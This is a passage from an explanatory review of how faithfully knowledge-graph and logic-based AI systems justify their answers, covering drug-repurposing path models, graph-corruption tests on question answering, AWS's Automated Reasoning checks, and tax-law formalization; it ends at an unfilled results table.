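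The paths in PoLo and MARS are faithful in the sense that they show the steps the agent took, but they do not explain why it chose those steps. TxGNN's paths need a further check because its predictor computes a score from many neighbours at once, without following a path.

Researchers could check whether a prediction depends on a particular link by deleting the link and running the model again. If they deleted the link between proteins A and B in the toy graph and the drug's score fell from 0.88 to 0.40, the prediction depended on that link. If the score fell only to 0.87, the model did not need that path, perhaps because another path supplied the same information. Researchers have also tested systems that answer questions from a graph by replacing true facts with false ones. Such tests can't show that the drug will work, because even a link the model depends on may be biologically wrong.

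### Missing and biased facts

A path can only use facts recorded in the graph. Huang and colleagues note that medical graphs may lack information about how microbes interact with the body, which matters for infectious diseases, and about which genetic variants cause disease. Some facts may also be out of date. A missing link between a drug and a disease usually means that nobody has established the drug as a treatment, not that the drug has failed. Training on such pairs as negative examples may teach a model to reject undiscovered treatments.

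Simple errors in the records can also break a path. Peixoto reports in *PrimeKG precision medicine knowledge graph* that 63 genes each appear as two nodes, for example under an old name and a current one. If a drug is linked to the old name and a disease to the current one, a program may miss the connection between them.

Well-studied drugs and proteins have more links partly because researchers have examined them more often. A model can therefore overestimate their biological importance, as TxGNN's bias toward old chemotherapies suggests. Removing links reduces this bias, but MARS's trimmed graph lost 88 percent of its protein interactions, including many that are presumably real. DeLong and colleagues suggest an alternative used in a system called REx, which accounts for how well connected each node is when calculating the reward. This approach may not require discarding as many facts.

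Common test methods often miss these problems. *Pharmacology Knowledge Graphs* (2026) warns that splitting known treatments at random into training and test sets can leak information and exaggerate accuracy. Testing a model on treatments discovered after its training data ends would be safer, but the database used in that study does not record when each treatment was established.

Loesch, Dumontier and Celebi, in *A Scoping Review of Neurosymbolic Reasoning over Ontologies and Knowledge Graphs*, examined 63 studies across many subjects, including biomedicine. The studies used 83 datasets, 57 of which appeared in only one study, which makes systems hard to compare. Forty studies reported how often a right answer came near the top of the list, and 31 reported the mean reciprocal rank. Far fewer measured whether predictions obeyed the rules or whether explanations were faithful. Loesch and colleagues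 point out that ranking scores do not measure whether a prediction rests on valid reasoning. On MARS's trimmed graph, anyone choosing by mean reciprocal rank alone would have picked MINERVA, whose predictions were the least likely to follow a biological mechanism.

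## Question answering with a corrupted knowledge graph: does the model use the facts it cites?

Shuffling the links in a drug graph hardly changed how well a path-following program predicted drug effects. Researchers can run a similar test on any system that cites facts from a knowledge graph to justify its answers, by changing the facts and seeing whether the answers change. The test matters for language models because developers connect them to graphs partly so that users can check where an answer came from.

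### How a model receives a graph

Each fact in a knowledge graph is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as "Lake Bled, located in, Slovenia". *Advancing Symbolic Integration in Large Language Models* (Rani, Mishra and Thakker, 2025) sorts methods by when they add such knowledge to a language model, from its first training to when it answers. Facts added when the model answers are the easiest to test, because they stay separate from the model's weights.

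Older question-answering systems encode the facts as numbers. They give each possible answer *y* to a question *x* the score

score(x, y) = C(text(x, y), graph(x, y))

where one network reads the words of the question and answer, another reads the facts that connect the things they mention, and a classifier *C* combines the two results. The graph network gives each path of facts a weight, and the system presents the path with the largest weight as its reason. But the words also reach the classifier directly, so the system may not need the path at all.

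Newer systems put knowledge graph triples in a language model's prompt and ask the model to quote the ones it used. The model can still answer from what it learned in training and then quote a triple that matches its answer.

### Altering every fact

Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, tested two systems that answer commonsense questions and two that recommend music or films. They trained each system with the true graph, froze the system's parameters, altered every link in the graph and tested the system again.

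They altered the graph in five ways. Swapping exchanges the relations of two random links. Replacement gives a link the least plausible relation available, so "child, at location, classroom" might become "child, made of, classroom". Rewiring connects "child" to something that was not its neighbour, and deletion removes all but ten links from the graph. The fifth method also replaces relations, but a program learns by trial and error which replacements make the graph least plausible while keeping the system accurate.

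To measure how far the meaning had changed, Raman and colleagues averaged the plausibility of the altered links:

meaning score = (1/N) Σ s(subject, relation, object)

Here *N* is the number of links in the altered graph, and *s* is a score between 0 and 1 from a separate model trained on the true graph. ConceptNet, the graph of everyday facts behind the commonsense questions, scored 0.94 before the changes. For one of the question sets, it scored 0.83 after swapping, 0.33 after replacement and about 0.32 after the learned replacements. Deletion left the score at 0.93 because the ten surviving links were still true, so a high score does not mean the graph is intact. Two measures of the graph's structure, where 1 means identical, fell to 0.16 or lower for every alteration.

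The table gives results for one question-answering system, MHGRN, and one recommender, KGCN. The question columns show the percentage of correct answers. The recommender columns show how often the system ranks an item the user chose above one the user did not choose, so 50 is no better than guessing. "No graph" refers to a separate system that never had a graph.

| Graph | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | Last.FM (music) | MovieLens (films) |
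|---|---|---|---|---|
| No graph | 53.4 | 62.0 | 50.8 | 91.3 |
| True graph | 57.2 | 68.0 | 56.0 | 96.6 |
| Swapping | 53.4 | 67.3 | 56.0 | 96.6 |
| Replacement | 52.2 | 67.6 | 56.0 | 96.5 |
| Rewiring | 52.2 | 67.0 | 56.0 | 96.2 |
| Deletion | 51.0 | 67.6 | 51.0 | 90.4 |
| Learned replacement | 55.5 | 67.7 | 56.0 | 96.5 |

The recommender did almost as well with false connections in its graph as with true ones, but it lost its whole advantage when the connections were removed. RippleNet, the other recommender, didn't use the relations either, but it did worse when its connections were wrong.

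The knowledge graph appears to add six points on OpenBookQA, but deleting nearly all of it lowered the score by only 0.4 points. When Raman and colleagues replaced the graph network's output with zeros, the system kept 4.4 of the six points. Most of the advantage therefore did not come from facts the system consulted while answering. Training with a graph may have improved the part of the system that reads the text.

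On CommonsenseQA, by contrast, the four simple alterations erased the entire gain, which suggests that the system did use the graph's content there. The learned replacements preserved a little over half of the gain, but the program that chose them was rewarded for keeping the answers correct. This shows only that a false graph can be built to work fairly well.

Three people rated the paths that MHGRN weighted most heavily on 30 questions it had answered correctly. One question concerned a man who chose not to print his cards because he wanted to be more personal. The true graph supplied "print, antonym, handwritten", which makes sense as a reason, while the altered graph supplied "print, not desires, handwritten". On a scale from 0 to 1, the raters scored the usefulness of the true graph's paths at 0.08 and 0.11 on the two question sets, compared with 0.12 and 0.10 for the altered graph's.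 The raters agreed with one another only slightly, but even the true paths did little to explain the answers.

### What follows if false facts work as well

If an answer depends on what a fact states, making the fact false should sometimes change the answer. If the system does equally well with false facts, its accuracy did not come from what the facts state, and a user who takes the cited facts as the reason for an answer is misled.

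Graphs can contain redundant facts, so a system that loses one can use another. This is a serious problem for tests that remove single facts. *KGRAG-Ex* (2025) removed different parts of a graph and compared how often the answer changed. Across 128 medical examples, removing a stretch of path had the most effect in 57, removing one node in 41, and removing one link in only 30. But Raman and colleagues altered every link, so no intact path was left. Redundancy could still explain some of their results for swapping, since swapping's meaning score of 0.83 suggests that many of the altered links remained plausible.

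Another reply is that the system can find the answer without the graph. On CommonsenseQA, a system without a graph gets 53.4 percent right, and the graph adds less than four points, so accuracy has little room to fall when the graph is corrupted. But if the words of the question were enough to produce the answer, a path through the graph was not the reason for it.

The system may also use the fact that two things are linked, but not how they are linked. In that case, the link between "print" and "handwritten" would still lead it to the right answer if the relation were changed, and the word "antonym" in the explanation would have played no part in the answer.

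Developers can also present the same stability as a strength. *Don't Worry About Quality* (2026) reports that the scores of its system, CS-RAG, stayed nearly the same when researchers added errors to its graph, while other systems got worse. CS-RAG can recover missing evidence from text, which is useful when a graph is unreliable, but if the text supplied the answer, the system should cite the text.

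The 2020 experiment was limited because it compared averages. If an altered graph turns five right answers wrong and five wrong answers right, accuracy stays the same even though ten answers depended on the graph. Later experiments with language models have tracked individual answers.

### Planning a path before answering

Some developers try to tie the answer to the graph from the start. Luo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning on Graphs*, introduced RoG, which works in three steps. Asked "Who is the child of Alice?", a language model first plans a sequence of relations, "married to, then father of". A search program follows that plan through the graph and finds that Alice is married to Bob, who is the father of Charlie. The model then reads this path and answers "Charlie". In symbols,

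P(answer) = Σ_z P(answer | question, plan z, graph) · P(z | question)

The plan can fail even when it is reasonable, because Bob may have had Charlie with someone else. RoG learns its plans from the shortest paths between the subject of a training question and the known answer, and a shortest path isn't necessarily a good reason for the answer.

RoG's first answer was correct for 85.7 percent of questions in WebQSP, a standard test, and 62.6 percent in the harder CWQ. The language model it was built on scored 64.4 and 34.6 percent without a graph, but RoG had also trained on similar questions. Adding RoG's plans to ChatGPT, with no further training, is a fairer test of what the paths contribute. This raised ChatGPT's score from 66.8 to 81.5 percent on WebQSP and from 39.9 to 52.7 percent on CWQ.

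RoG's developers also replaced the planned paths with random ones. RoG's score, which runs from 0 to 100 and covers all the answers to a question, fell from 70.8 to 35.2 on WebQSP, below the 49.7 it reached with no paths. On CWQ, it fell from 56.2 to 37.6, slightly above the 33.8 it reached with no paths. Unlike the recommender, RoG clearly depended on which facts it received.

RoG could still misstate the path. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-constrained Reasoning*, cite an analysis that found such errors in 33 percent of its reasoning. Their own system, GCR, makes them impossible. It stores the paths near the question's subject in an index and multiplies the probability of each next piece of text by

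1 if the text so far begins a real path, 0 otherwise

The model can therefore write only paths that exist in the graph. A second, general-purpose language model reads ten of these paths, each with a proposed answer, and gives the final answer. GCR scored 74.1 on WebQSP and 61.7 on CWQ, compared with RoG's 70.8 and 56.2. *Reason-Align-Respond* (2025) also requires each step to match a triple in the graph.

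In the GCR paper, a path is "faithful" if it exists in the graph. By that measure, GCR is 100 percent faithful, but a real path may have had no influence on the answer. In the paper's tests, removing the constraint hardly changed the share of correct answers on CWQ, although only 48.1 percent of those answers came with a real path. In one case, the unconstrained model wrote that a football player was born in Tampa and then correctly answered "Mobile, Alabama". The constraint replaces "Tampa" with "Mobile" in the path, which makes the explanation true but does not show that the model needed the path to answer.

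One way to guarantee that an answer comes from the cited facts is to have a program query the graph and return the result. *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2026) gives full credit for answers produced this way, half credit if a language model has to choose among the results, and none if the model answers from memory. The query may still misrepresent the question.

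### Changing the facts in a prompt

In *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, Canedo (2026) gave six language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google 125 questions, each with about 50 triples, then replaced the triples with those for a different question. One prompt told the models to use only the supplied facts, and another let them add their own knowledge. Scores from 0 to 1 measure how closely the answers match the right ones.

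| Facts in the prompt | Supplied facts only | Own knowledge allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Right facts | 0.579 | 0.627 |
| Facts for another question | 0.005 | 0.231 |
| No facts | 0.035 | Not tested |

The 0.231 score came almost entirely from the models' memory. With the wrong facts, they scored 0.551 on questions they could answer without a graph and 0.006 on questions they couldn't. A company whose graph holds private records should expect results closer to 0.006, because the model has no memory of those records.

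The facts on the path to the answer mattered far more than the facts around it. When Canedo kept that path but replaced all the other triples with irrelevant ones, the score changed by only 0.003. *MissDiag* (2026) likewise found that removing facts next to the answer hurt performance most consistently, while removing other context could be harmless or even helpful.

Canedo also measured the share of cited triples that appeared in the prompt, which was 91 percent with relevant surroundings and 89 percent with irrelevant ones. This measure detects invented citations but, like GCR's, does not show whether a real citation affected the answer.

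Replacing a whole set of facts with unrelated ones removes the right evidence but doesn't suggest another answer. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham Van and Tran (2026) ran a more targeted test called GRACE. They kept each question the same but varied the graph, supplying the true graph, one missing a necessary fact, one whose facts led to a wrong answer, or one with both the true and the false facts.

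When the graph contained false facts, Qwen correctly answered only 8.2 percent of the questions it could answer without a graph, and Llama only 12.0 percent, although the prompt let them use their own knowledge. Llama repeated a false answer or gave another wrong one in 19.9 percent of these cases and gave no answer in most of the rest, so the false facts changed its behavior even when it did not repeat them.

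*Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* (2026) tested whether a Qwen model uses the content of a cause-and-effect graph. The model received only a graph and a hypothesis to judge. When the researchers substituted a graph that implied a different answer, the model switched to that answer in 173 of 192 cases. As a control, they kept the graph's content and changed only its format, and the answer switched in 2 of 192 cases, so the model was responding to the content.

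These results don't show whether models generally follow a graph or their memory. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025), a survey, describes studies that reached opposite conclusions. One found that models readily accept a coherent source when it is the only one, but rely more on their memory when given evidence on both sides. *Task Matters* (2025) found that models drew on memory even when the task required them to use only the supplied text. The models in these experiments are also weaker than the best ones now available, which may have more of the answers in memory.

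A model that follows its graph can explain itself faithfully and still be wrong. Suppose it scores +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. If a share π of its graphs is right, its average score is

S(π) = π · S(right graphs) + (1 − π) · S(wrong graphs)

Pham Van and Tran found that methods that treat the graph as correct scored about 70 percent when it was right and −60 percent when it was wrong. At those rates, such a method would average 57 percent if 90 percent of its graphs were right, but would fall below zero if fewer than 46 percent were.

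One remedy is to have the model write down its own knowledge of the facts before answering, then report both what is in the graph and what its own knowledge suggests. With these notes, the share of correct answers despite a wrong graph rose from 8.2 to 67.0 percent for Qwen and from 12.0 to 32.2 percent for Llama. The full system needs an estimate of how often the graph is right, and it does not help if the model lacks the relevant knowledge. On questions about housing law, the system scored 2.0 with Qwen, compared with 11.4 for a plain prompt.

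### A test for cited facts

Anyone who can edit a system's graph can run a simple version of these experiments:

1. Collect questions that the system answers correctly while citing a fact.
2. Ask each question again with no graph.
3. Ask it once more with the cited fact changed to a plausible false one that implies a different answer.
4. Compare the three answers to each question, not just the average accuracy.

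Suppose the question is which country Lake Bled is in, and the altered graph places it in Croatia. The table shows invented results for 100 questions, with the Lake Bled question as the example for each pattern.

| True graph | No graph | Altered graph | Questions | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slovenia | No answer | Croatia | 30 | The cited fact supplied the answer |
| Slovenia | Slovenia | Croatia | 25 | The cited fact can override memory |
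| Slovenia | Slovenia | Slovenia | 35 | The answer did not need the cited fact |
| Slovenia | No answer | Slovenia | 10 | Another fact in the graph gave the answer away |

The answer follows the cited fact in 55 of the 100 cases. All 100 citations are true and relevant, so a user reading them could not tell these 55 cases from the other 45. In the second row, the uncorrupted graph agrees with the model's memory, so the test can't determine which one produced the original answer. It shows only that the model follows the cited fact when the two conflict.

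In the third row, the model may have ignored the graph, or it may have read the false fact and rejected it because it contradicted the training data. A tester can avoid this ambiguity by using invented people and places that cannot have appeared in training. For the last row, the tester can also find and alter other clues, such as a triple placing the town of Bled in Slovenia.

The prompt's instructions have to stay the same across the conditions being compared. Canedo first compared models told to use only the graph with models that had no graph and no such restriction. The graph seemed to make answers worse on questions that needed three or four steps. When he gave both groups the same instruction, the graph improved three-step answers by 0.268 and the four-step result was positive but inconclusive, so he retracted the original finding.

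A tester should also rerun the true graph with its facts reordered or reformatted, to see how often answers change even though the facts haven't. If 5 of 100 answers change in that test, a few of the 55 changes may also be accidental.

Some facts influence an answer without changing it. If the system reveals its probabilities, a tester can measure this with the formula that *LIFT* (2025) applies to steps in a model's written reasoning:

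effect of a fact = log P(answer | original facts) − log P(answer | altered facts)

If the probability of "Slovenia" falls from 0.90 to 0.30, the effect is 1.10, compared with 0.02 if it falls only to 0.88. Many commercial systems do not provide these probabilities. For those systems, *XGRAG* (2026) proposes comparing the meanings of the two written answers instead.

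## Amazon's policy checker: proving that a chatbot's answer follows from the rules

A company may care more about whether a chatbot's answer is right under the company's rules than about how the chatbot produced it. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a traveller that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. He sued the airline and won, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Turns to Ancient Logic to Tackle Modern AI’s Hallucinations*.

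Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks, which is meant to catch such mistakes before a customer sees them. AWS announced a preview in December 2024 and released the service in August 2025. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, nearly all of whom work for AWS, explains how the service works and reports how well it did in tests.

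### From a policy document to rules

Before the chatbot goes into use, a language model translates the company's policy into logic, a step called formalization. The program splits the document into passages. In each one, the model picks out the statements that can become rules, defines the variables they need and writes the rules in SMT-LIB, a standard language for solvers. If a park charges 75 percent of its regular fee in the low season, the rule is

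(=> isLowSeason (= admissionFee (* 0.75 baseFee)))

The arrow means "if … then", and each operator comes before the things it applies to. When a rule has an error, such as bad syntax, the program sends the rule back to the model to be fixed.

Because the model handles the passages separately, it may use different names for the same thing or reuse a name for something else. The program therefore merges variables with similar meanings and renames those that share a name but differ in meaning. A 274-page document produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules.

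Experts can then vet the rules, although the service doesn't require it. A program warns them about unused variables and contradictory rules. They can read each rule in SMT-LIB or in plain English, which the service generates from fixed templates so that no language model can introduce mistakes. They can also write test questions with the verdicts they expect, or have the solver generate test cases from the rules. If an expert disagrees with the verdict on a generated case, the mistake must be in the rules, because the case was generated in logic and no model had to translate it.

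### Checking an answer

After the chatbot answers a question, language models translate the exchange into premises and a conclusion. For example, "Since you have at least $50, you can enter the park" becomes the premise that the visitor has at least $50 and the conclusion that entry is allowed.

By default, three models translate each exchange separately, and a solver compares the results. This is called redundant translation. The translations don't have to use the same symbols, since "at least 50" and "not less than 50" mean the same thing. For premises *P* and conclusion *C*, the service calculates

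confidence = (translations that imply "if P, then C" and do not rule out P) / (all translations)

The second condition is there because a translation that rules out *P* would imply any conclusion about what happens if *P* is true. If two models translate the conclusion as "entry is not allowed" and the third as "entry is allowed", the confidences of the two versions are 2/3 and 1/3. The default threshold is 3/3, so the service would approve neither.

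The solver then compares the premises and conclusion with the policy's rules, *M*. There are seven possible verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Too complex | The text or its translation is too long | Over the size limit |
| Translation ambiguous | Too few translations agree | Confidence below the threshold |
| No translations | The policy's variables cannot express the text | No usable translation |
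| Impossible | The premises contradict the rules | M ⊨ ¬P |
| Invalid | The conclusion must be false | M ∧ P ⊨ ¬C |
| Valid | The conclusion must be true | M ∧ P ⊨ C |
| Satisfiable | The conclusion could be true or false | Neither of the last two |

The symbol ⊨ means that what is on its right follows from what is on its left. The solver tests for "impossible" first because it could otherwise prove any answer from premises that break the rules.

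For the verdicts "valid", "invalid" and "impossible", the service returns the rules that the solver used, and another program can check the proof. This record justifies the verdict, but it doesn't explain why the chatbot gave its answer, which may have been a correct guess.

### A senior with $35.40

An and colleagues illustrate the service with an invented park. Regular admission is $50, or $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40 percent off, but any discount comes with a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half their admission with credits, which come in packs of five. Each credit costs 60 cents and is worth $1. Anyone who uses credits gets a discount of at most 25 percent. A 10 percent tax applies to the final expense.

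A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit in the low season, and the chatbot replies that she doesn't have enough. This is wrong, because she can get in by buying 15 credits:

| | Without credits | With 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season admission | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the senior discount | $22.50 | $28.125 |
| With the processing fee | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| What she spends before tax | $32.50 | $9 on credits + $23.125 in cash = $32.125 |
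| With tax | $35.75 | $35.34 |

Two language models from Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, judged the chatbot's answer valid. Both considered credits but dismissed them because their discount was smaller, without working out the total.

The service returned "satisfiable", with one scenario in which the senior uses 15 credits and gets in and another in which she uses none and doesn't. It therefore neither approved the answer nor marked it invalid. She was asking whether there is any way to get in, but the translation treats her use of credits as a fact nobody has stated yet. The service's logic has no quantifiers, so a rule cannot express "there is some number of credits for which this works."

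The result also depends on how one reads the tax rule. An and colleagues apply the tax to the $32.125 that she spends. If the park taxed the full admission of $38.125 instead, she would need $35.94 and the chatbot would be right. A solver can't settle this, because it works from whichever reading the formalization contains. The published scenarios also use the variable "finalAdmissionFee" for a fee before tax in one and after tax in the other, an inconsistency that an expert vetting the rules would want to look into.

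### What 99 percent soundness means

For their main test, An and colleagues adapted ConditionalQA, a set of questions about policy documents whose answers often hold only under certain conditions. Their version, ConditionalQA-logic, has 377 valid answers and 186 that are not valid, most of which they made by altering correct answers, for example by reversing them or removing a condition. They tested every answer three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions, using rules that nobody had vetted.

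| Checker | Valid answers approved (of 1,131) | Other answers approved (of 558) | Soundness | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 94.4% | 14.9% |
| AWS, two of three agree | 191 | 14 | 99.2% | 93.2% | 16.9% |
| AWS, one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 92.2% | 28.0% |
| Three language-model votes agree | 366 | 30 | 98.2% | 92.4% | 32.4% |
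| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 97.1% | 92.7% | 55.0% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 976 | 118 | 93.0% | 89.2% | 86.3% |
| LINC | 75 | 1 | 99.9% | 98.7% | 6.6% |

With extended thinking, a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers. SelfCheckGPT looks for inconsistencies between several answers from a language model. LINC, an earlier system that also uses translation and a theorem prover, failed to produce a verdict in 696 of the 1,689 decisions.

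The figures for the strictest AWS setting come from these counts:

soundness = 1 − 10 / 1,689 = 99.4%

precision = 169 / (169 + 10) = 94.4%

recall = 169 / 1,131 = 14.9%

In logic, a sound method never proves anything false, but An and colleagues define soundness as the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals. A checker that approves nothing is therefore 100 percent sound. One that approved 30 of the 1,689 answers at random would, on average, correctly approve 20 and wrongly approve 10. Its soundness would be 99.4 percent, the same as the strictest setting's.

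Much of the service's advantage in soundness over Sonnet 4.5 comes from approving fewer answers. Sonnet approved 671 answers. If a company randomly discarded all but 179 of them, about 13 of those left would be wrong. Soundness would rise to 99.2 percent, above An and colleagues' target of 99 percent, and recall would fall to about the service's level.

Such discarding doesn't affect precision, and on that measure the service and Sonnet are much closer. About one in 18 of the service's approvals was wrong, compared with one in 14 of Sonnet's. Even this difference is uncertain, because every answer was tested three times, so the service's ten wrong approvals may involve as few as four different answers.

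AWS has described the results more favorably. In *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), it advertises "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct responses. Accuracy normally means the share of all decisions that are right. By that measure, the checker scored 42 percent at its strictest setting, while approving every answer would have scored 67 percent. In June 2026, AWS wrote that the check "never asserts something it cannot prove." That may be true of the formal statements, but ten approvals were still wrong, most likely because the solver based its proofs on mistaken translations.

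Anthropic has since replaced Sonnet 4.5 with stronger models, so these figures don't show how the service compares with a current language model. Better models should also improve the service's translations.

### The case for a cautious checker

An and colleagues chose soundness because their customers run chatbots that handle thousands of exchanges a day and want to know how likely each exchange is to end in a wrong approval. They don't count a withheld approval as a failure, because the chatbot can revise its answer or pass the customer to a person. Wrongly approving an answer does harm, for example when the answer tells someone they qualify for a loan at 0 percent interest.

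*Position* (2026) argues that even strong learned judges accept wrong answers too often for uses that allow fewer than 1 percent violations, so a solver or proof checker should make the final decision. In the AWS test, however, errors still got through even though a solver made the final decision.

Compared with Sonnet 4.5, the service's strictest setting avoided 39 wrong approvals but left 492 more answers unapproved. If a person has to deal with each of those extra answers, the service is cheaper when one wrong approval costs more than handling about 13 of them, as it easily would if it led to a lawsuit.

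The more often the chatbot is right, the more extra referrals the stricter checker makes for each wrong approval it prevents. In the test, a third of the answers were not valid. If a chatbot instead gave 950 valid answers in 1,000, and both checkers made mistakes at the same rates as before, Sonnet would wrongly approve about 4.4 answers and the service about 0.9, but the service would leave 384 more answers unapproved. The service would then be the better choice only if one wrong approval did more harm than about 110 referrals.

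### What redundant translation catches

Requiring three translations to agree, instead of using just one, removed 17 of the 27 wrong approvals. It also removed 148 of the 317 correct ones, or nearly nine for each wrong one removed. Precision rose only from 92.2 to 94.4 percent. Requiring just two of the three to agree restored 22 correct approvals and 4 wrong ones.

Like the comparison of separately trained digit networks, redundant translation misses any mistake all the models share. It also can't detect a mistake in the formalized rules, because all three models translate into the same variables and the solver applies the same rules to every version. If the formalization had turned "older than 65" into "younger than 65", the verdict would be wrong even if the models agreed perfectly about the visitor's age. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026), which names the AWS service as an example of this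 design, calls the guarantee it provides "powerful but conditional."

Redundancy also slows each check, which requires three language model calls and takes 5 to 15 seconds on average. A customer waiting for a reply would notice the delay.

### Sending the verdict back to the chatbot

The service's feedback can help a chatbot improve an answer that fails the check. In the park example, the two scenarios differ in the use of credits, so the chatbot could reply that $35.40 is enough if the visitor buys 15 credits.

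An and colleagues tested such revisions on customer policies from six businesses, after people had vetted the rules. The service judged 9 percent of the answers valid at first and 46 percent valid after three rounds of feedback and revision. Within five rounds, the language model turned 83 percent of the answers first judged "invalid" and 69 percent of those first judged "satisfiable" into valid ones, but only 25 percent of those with ambiguous translations and none of those first judged "impossible". Rewording the answer seldom helps when the policy lacks a variable or contradicts itself.

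On ConditionalQA-logic, where nobody had vetted the rules, the share of answers that the AWS service judged valid rose only from 10.5 to 23.6 percent after ten rounds. By then, some checkers based on language models approved more than 99 percent of answers, including answers to all 14 questions that human annotators had marked as unanswerable from the text. The AWS service approved an answer to one of those 14. This is good evidence that the service is less likely than those checkers to approve an unsupported answer over repeated rounds.

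It is less clear that the other approved answers were right, because they had been revised to satisfy the service that approved them. An and colleagues therefore had other checkers judge the final answers. The service approved 23.6 percent of all the answers, but a panel of three language-model votes rejected more than four in ten of those, or about 10 percent of all the answers. The panel makes mistakes too, and no person checked which judgment was right, apart from the labels on the 14 unanswerable questions.

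### When the policy itself is ambiguous

Having a person vet the rules can help more than redundant translation because it corrects the rules that every check relies on. An and colleagues formalized Ryanair's refund policy twice, once automatically and once with a person revising the rules, and tested both versions on 62 statements and answers.

| | Valid answers approved (of 44) | Other answers approved (of 18) | Soundness | Recall |
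|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without vetting | 11 | 2 | 96.8% | 25.0% |
| With vetting | 20 | 0 | 100% | 45.5% |

Vetting reduced wrong approvals and increased correct ones, whereas redundancy had reduced both. Vetting took several hours, but a company can use the vetted rules for all its later checks. The test is small, however. A checker that approves a tenth of all wrong answers would have a 15 percent chance of approving none out of 18. The person vetting the rules had also run some of the tests during the revision, and only about a third of the tests were new.

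Some of the problems were in Ryanair's text. Passengers may be entitled to a refund if their departure is delayed by at least five hours, but the policy doesn't specify whether this includes those who took the delayed flight. It is also unclear about what happens if a death occurs on the day of travel rather than before it. Someone at the airline has to decide what the policy means before any translation can be correct.

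Other problems arose because people and solvers read exceptions differently. The policy first states that passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated get no refund. Later, it grants refunds in several special cases, such as when the airline denied the passenger boarding. A person understands that the later passage overrides the earlier one. The automatic formalization made both into rules without exceptions:

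IF the flight operated AND the passenger did not travel, THEN no refund

IF the airline denied boarding, THEN refund

Under the two rules, a passenger denied boarding on a flight that operated would be both entitled and not entitled to a refund. When the chatbot correctly told such a passenger that he could have a refund, the service returned "impossible" and listed the two rules. The expert could then add the exception to the first rule. A company that used the verdict only to block answers would have blocked a correct one and missed the error in its formalized rules.

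An and colleagues also warn that tables, cross-references and unstated assumptions are hard to formalize without human help.

### Use and outside tests

The service is also used outside customer chatbots. AWS describes an Amazon Logistics team that uses it to check proposals for installing electric-vehicle chargers against formalized technical requirements, with experts still involved in every decision. *VERAFI* (2025) applies similar policy formalization to AI agents that answer financial questions.

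AWS is now extending the approach from AI systems' answers to the actions of AI agents. Millward (2026), in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*, reports that a new service, Greenlight, turns plain-language policies into rules that limit what agents can do. The service was still in preview in early December. Mistakes in translating policies into rules could matter more for agents, because an agent may carry out a wrongly approved action before anyone reads about it.

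Other researchers are trying to get more use out of answers that a solver can't fully prove. *Prove What You Can* (2026) breaks a language model's reasoning into steps and has a theorem prover check each one separately. A step that the method can't translate or prove doesn't count against the answer, and the share of proved steps indicates how reliable the answer is. A company could use this share to decide which answers a person should review first. The AWS service gives no partial credit for an answer whose conclusion is only "satisfiable".

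Nobody outside Amazon appears to have published a test of Automated Reasoning checks. Any AWS customer can use the service, but ConditionalQA-logic is not public, so other researchers can't repeat the main experiment exactly. An and colleagues acknowledge that their altered answers may not resemble the mistakes chatbots make. An outside team could collect real mistakes from a company's chatbot, have people who know the policy label them, and compare the service with a current language model at the same recall.

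## Tax, contracts and logic problems: does the formal version say what the text says?

Most of the wrong approvals in Amazon's test probably came from mistakes in translating the text into formal logic, since the solver's reasoning is reliable. Tax law is convenient for studying such mistakes because each case has one right amount and the cost of an error can be measured in money.

Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2020), in *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering*, simplified nine sections of the US tax code and wrote 376 short cases to create a test called SARA. Of these cases, 276 have a yes-or-no question, such as whether a rule applies to Alice, and the other 100 require calculating how much tax someone owes. Under one rule, a person with a taxable income between $22,100 and $53,500 pays $3,315 plus 28 percent of the income above $22,100,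 so someone with a taxable income of $30,000 owes $5,527. Calculating the tax first requires working out whether the person counts as married, what they may deduct and who their dependents are.

The researchers also translated every rule and case by hand into Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of facts and rules. "Alice and Bob got married on January 24th, 1993" becomes four facts: there is a marriage, Alice is a party to it, Bob is a party to it, and it began on that date. With these translations, a solver answers every case correctly. The difficulty is therefore in the translation, where a small mistake can make the answer badly wrong. If a program leaves out the fact about Bob, the solver may tax Alice as single.

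### Letting a language model write the program

*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tested whether language models can do this translation. It used the 100 cases about amounts and counted an answer as correct only if it was right to the nearest dollar.

In the direct method, the model read the law and the case and calculated the tax itself. In the program method, it wrote Prolog for both the rules and the facts, and a solver ran the program. If the program failed or took more than 10 seconds, the system abstained. With expert rules, the model received hand-written Prolog for the law and five similar cases with their translations, and wrote Prolog only for the facts of the new case.

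To weigh wrong answers against abstentions, the researchers estimated the cost of each:

- If the answer is too high, the cost is the amount overpaid.
- If it is too low by more than $5,000 and by more than 10 percent of the tax, the cost is a penalty of 20 percent of the shortfall.
- An abstention costs $270, the average amount an American spends on filing taxes.
- Anything else costs nothing.

Suppose the true tax is $10,000. An answer of $12,000 costs $2,000, and an answer of $3,000 costs 20 percent of the $7,000 shortfall, or $1,400. An answer of $8,000 is also off by $2,000 but costs nothing.

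The table gives the results for three OpenAI models.

| Method | Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
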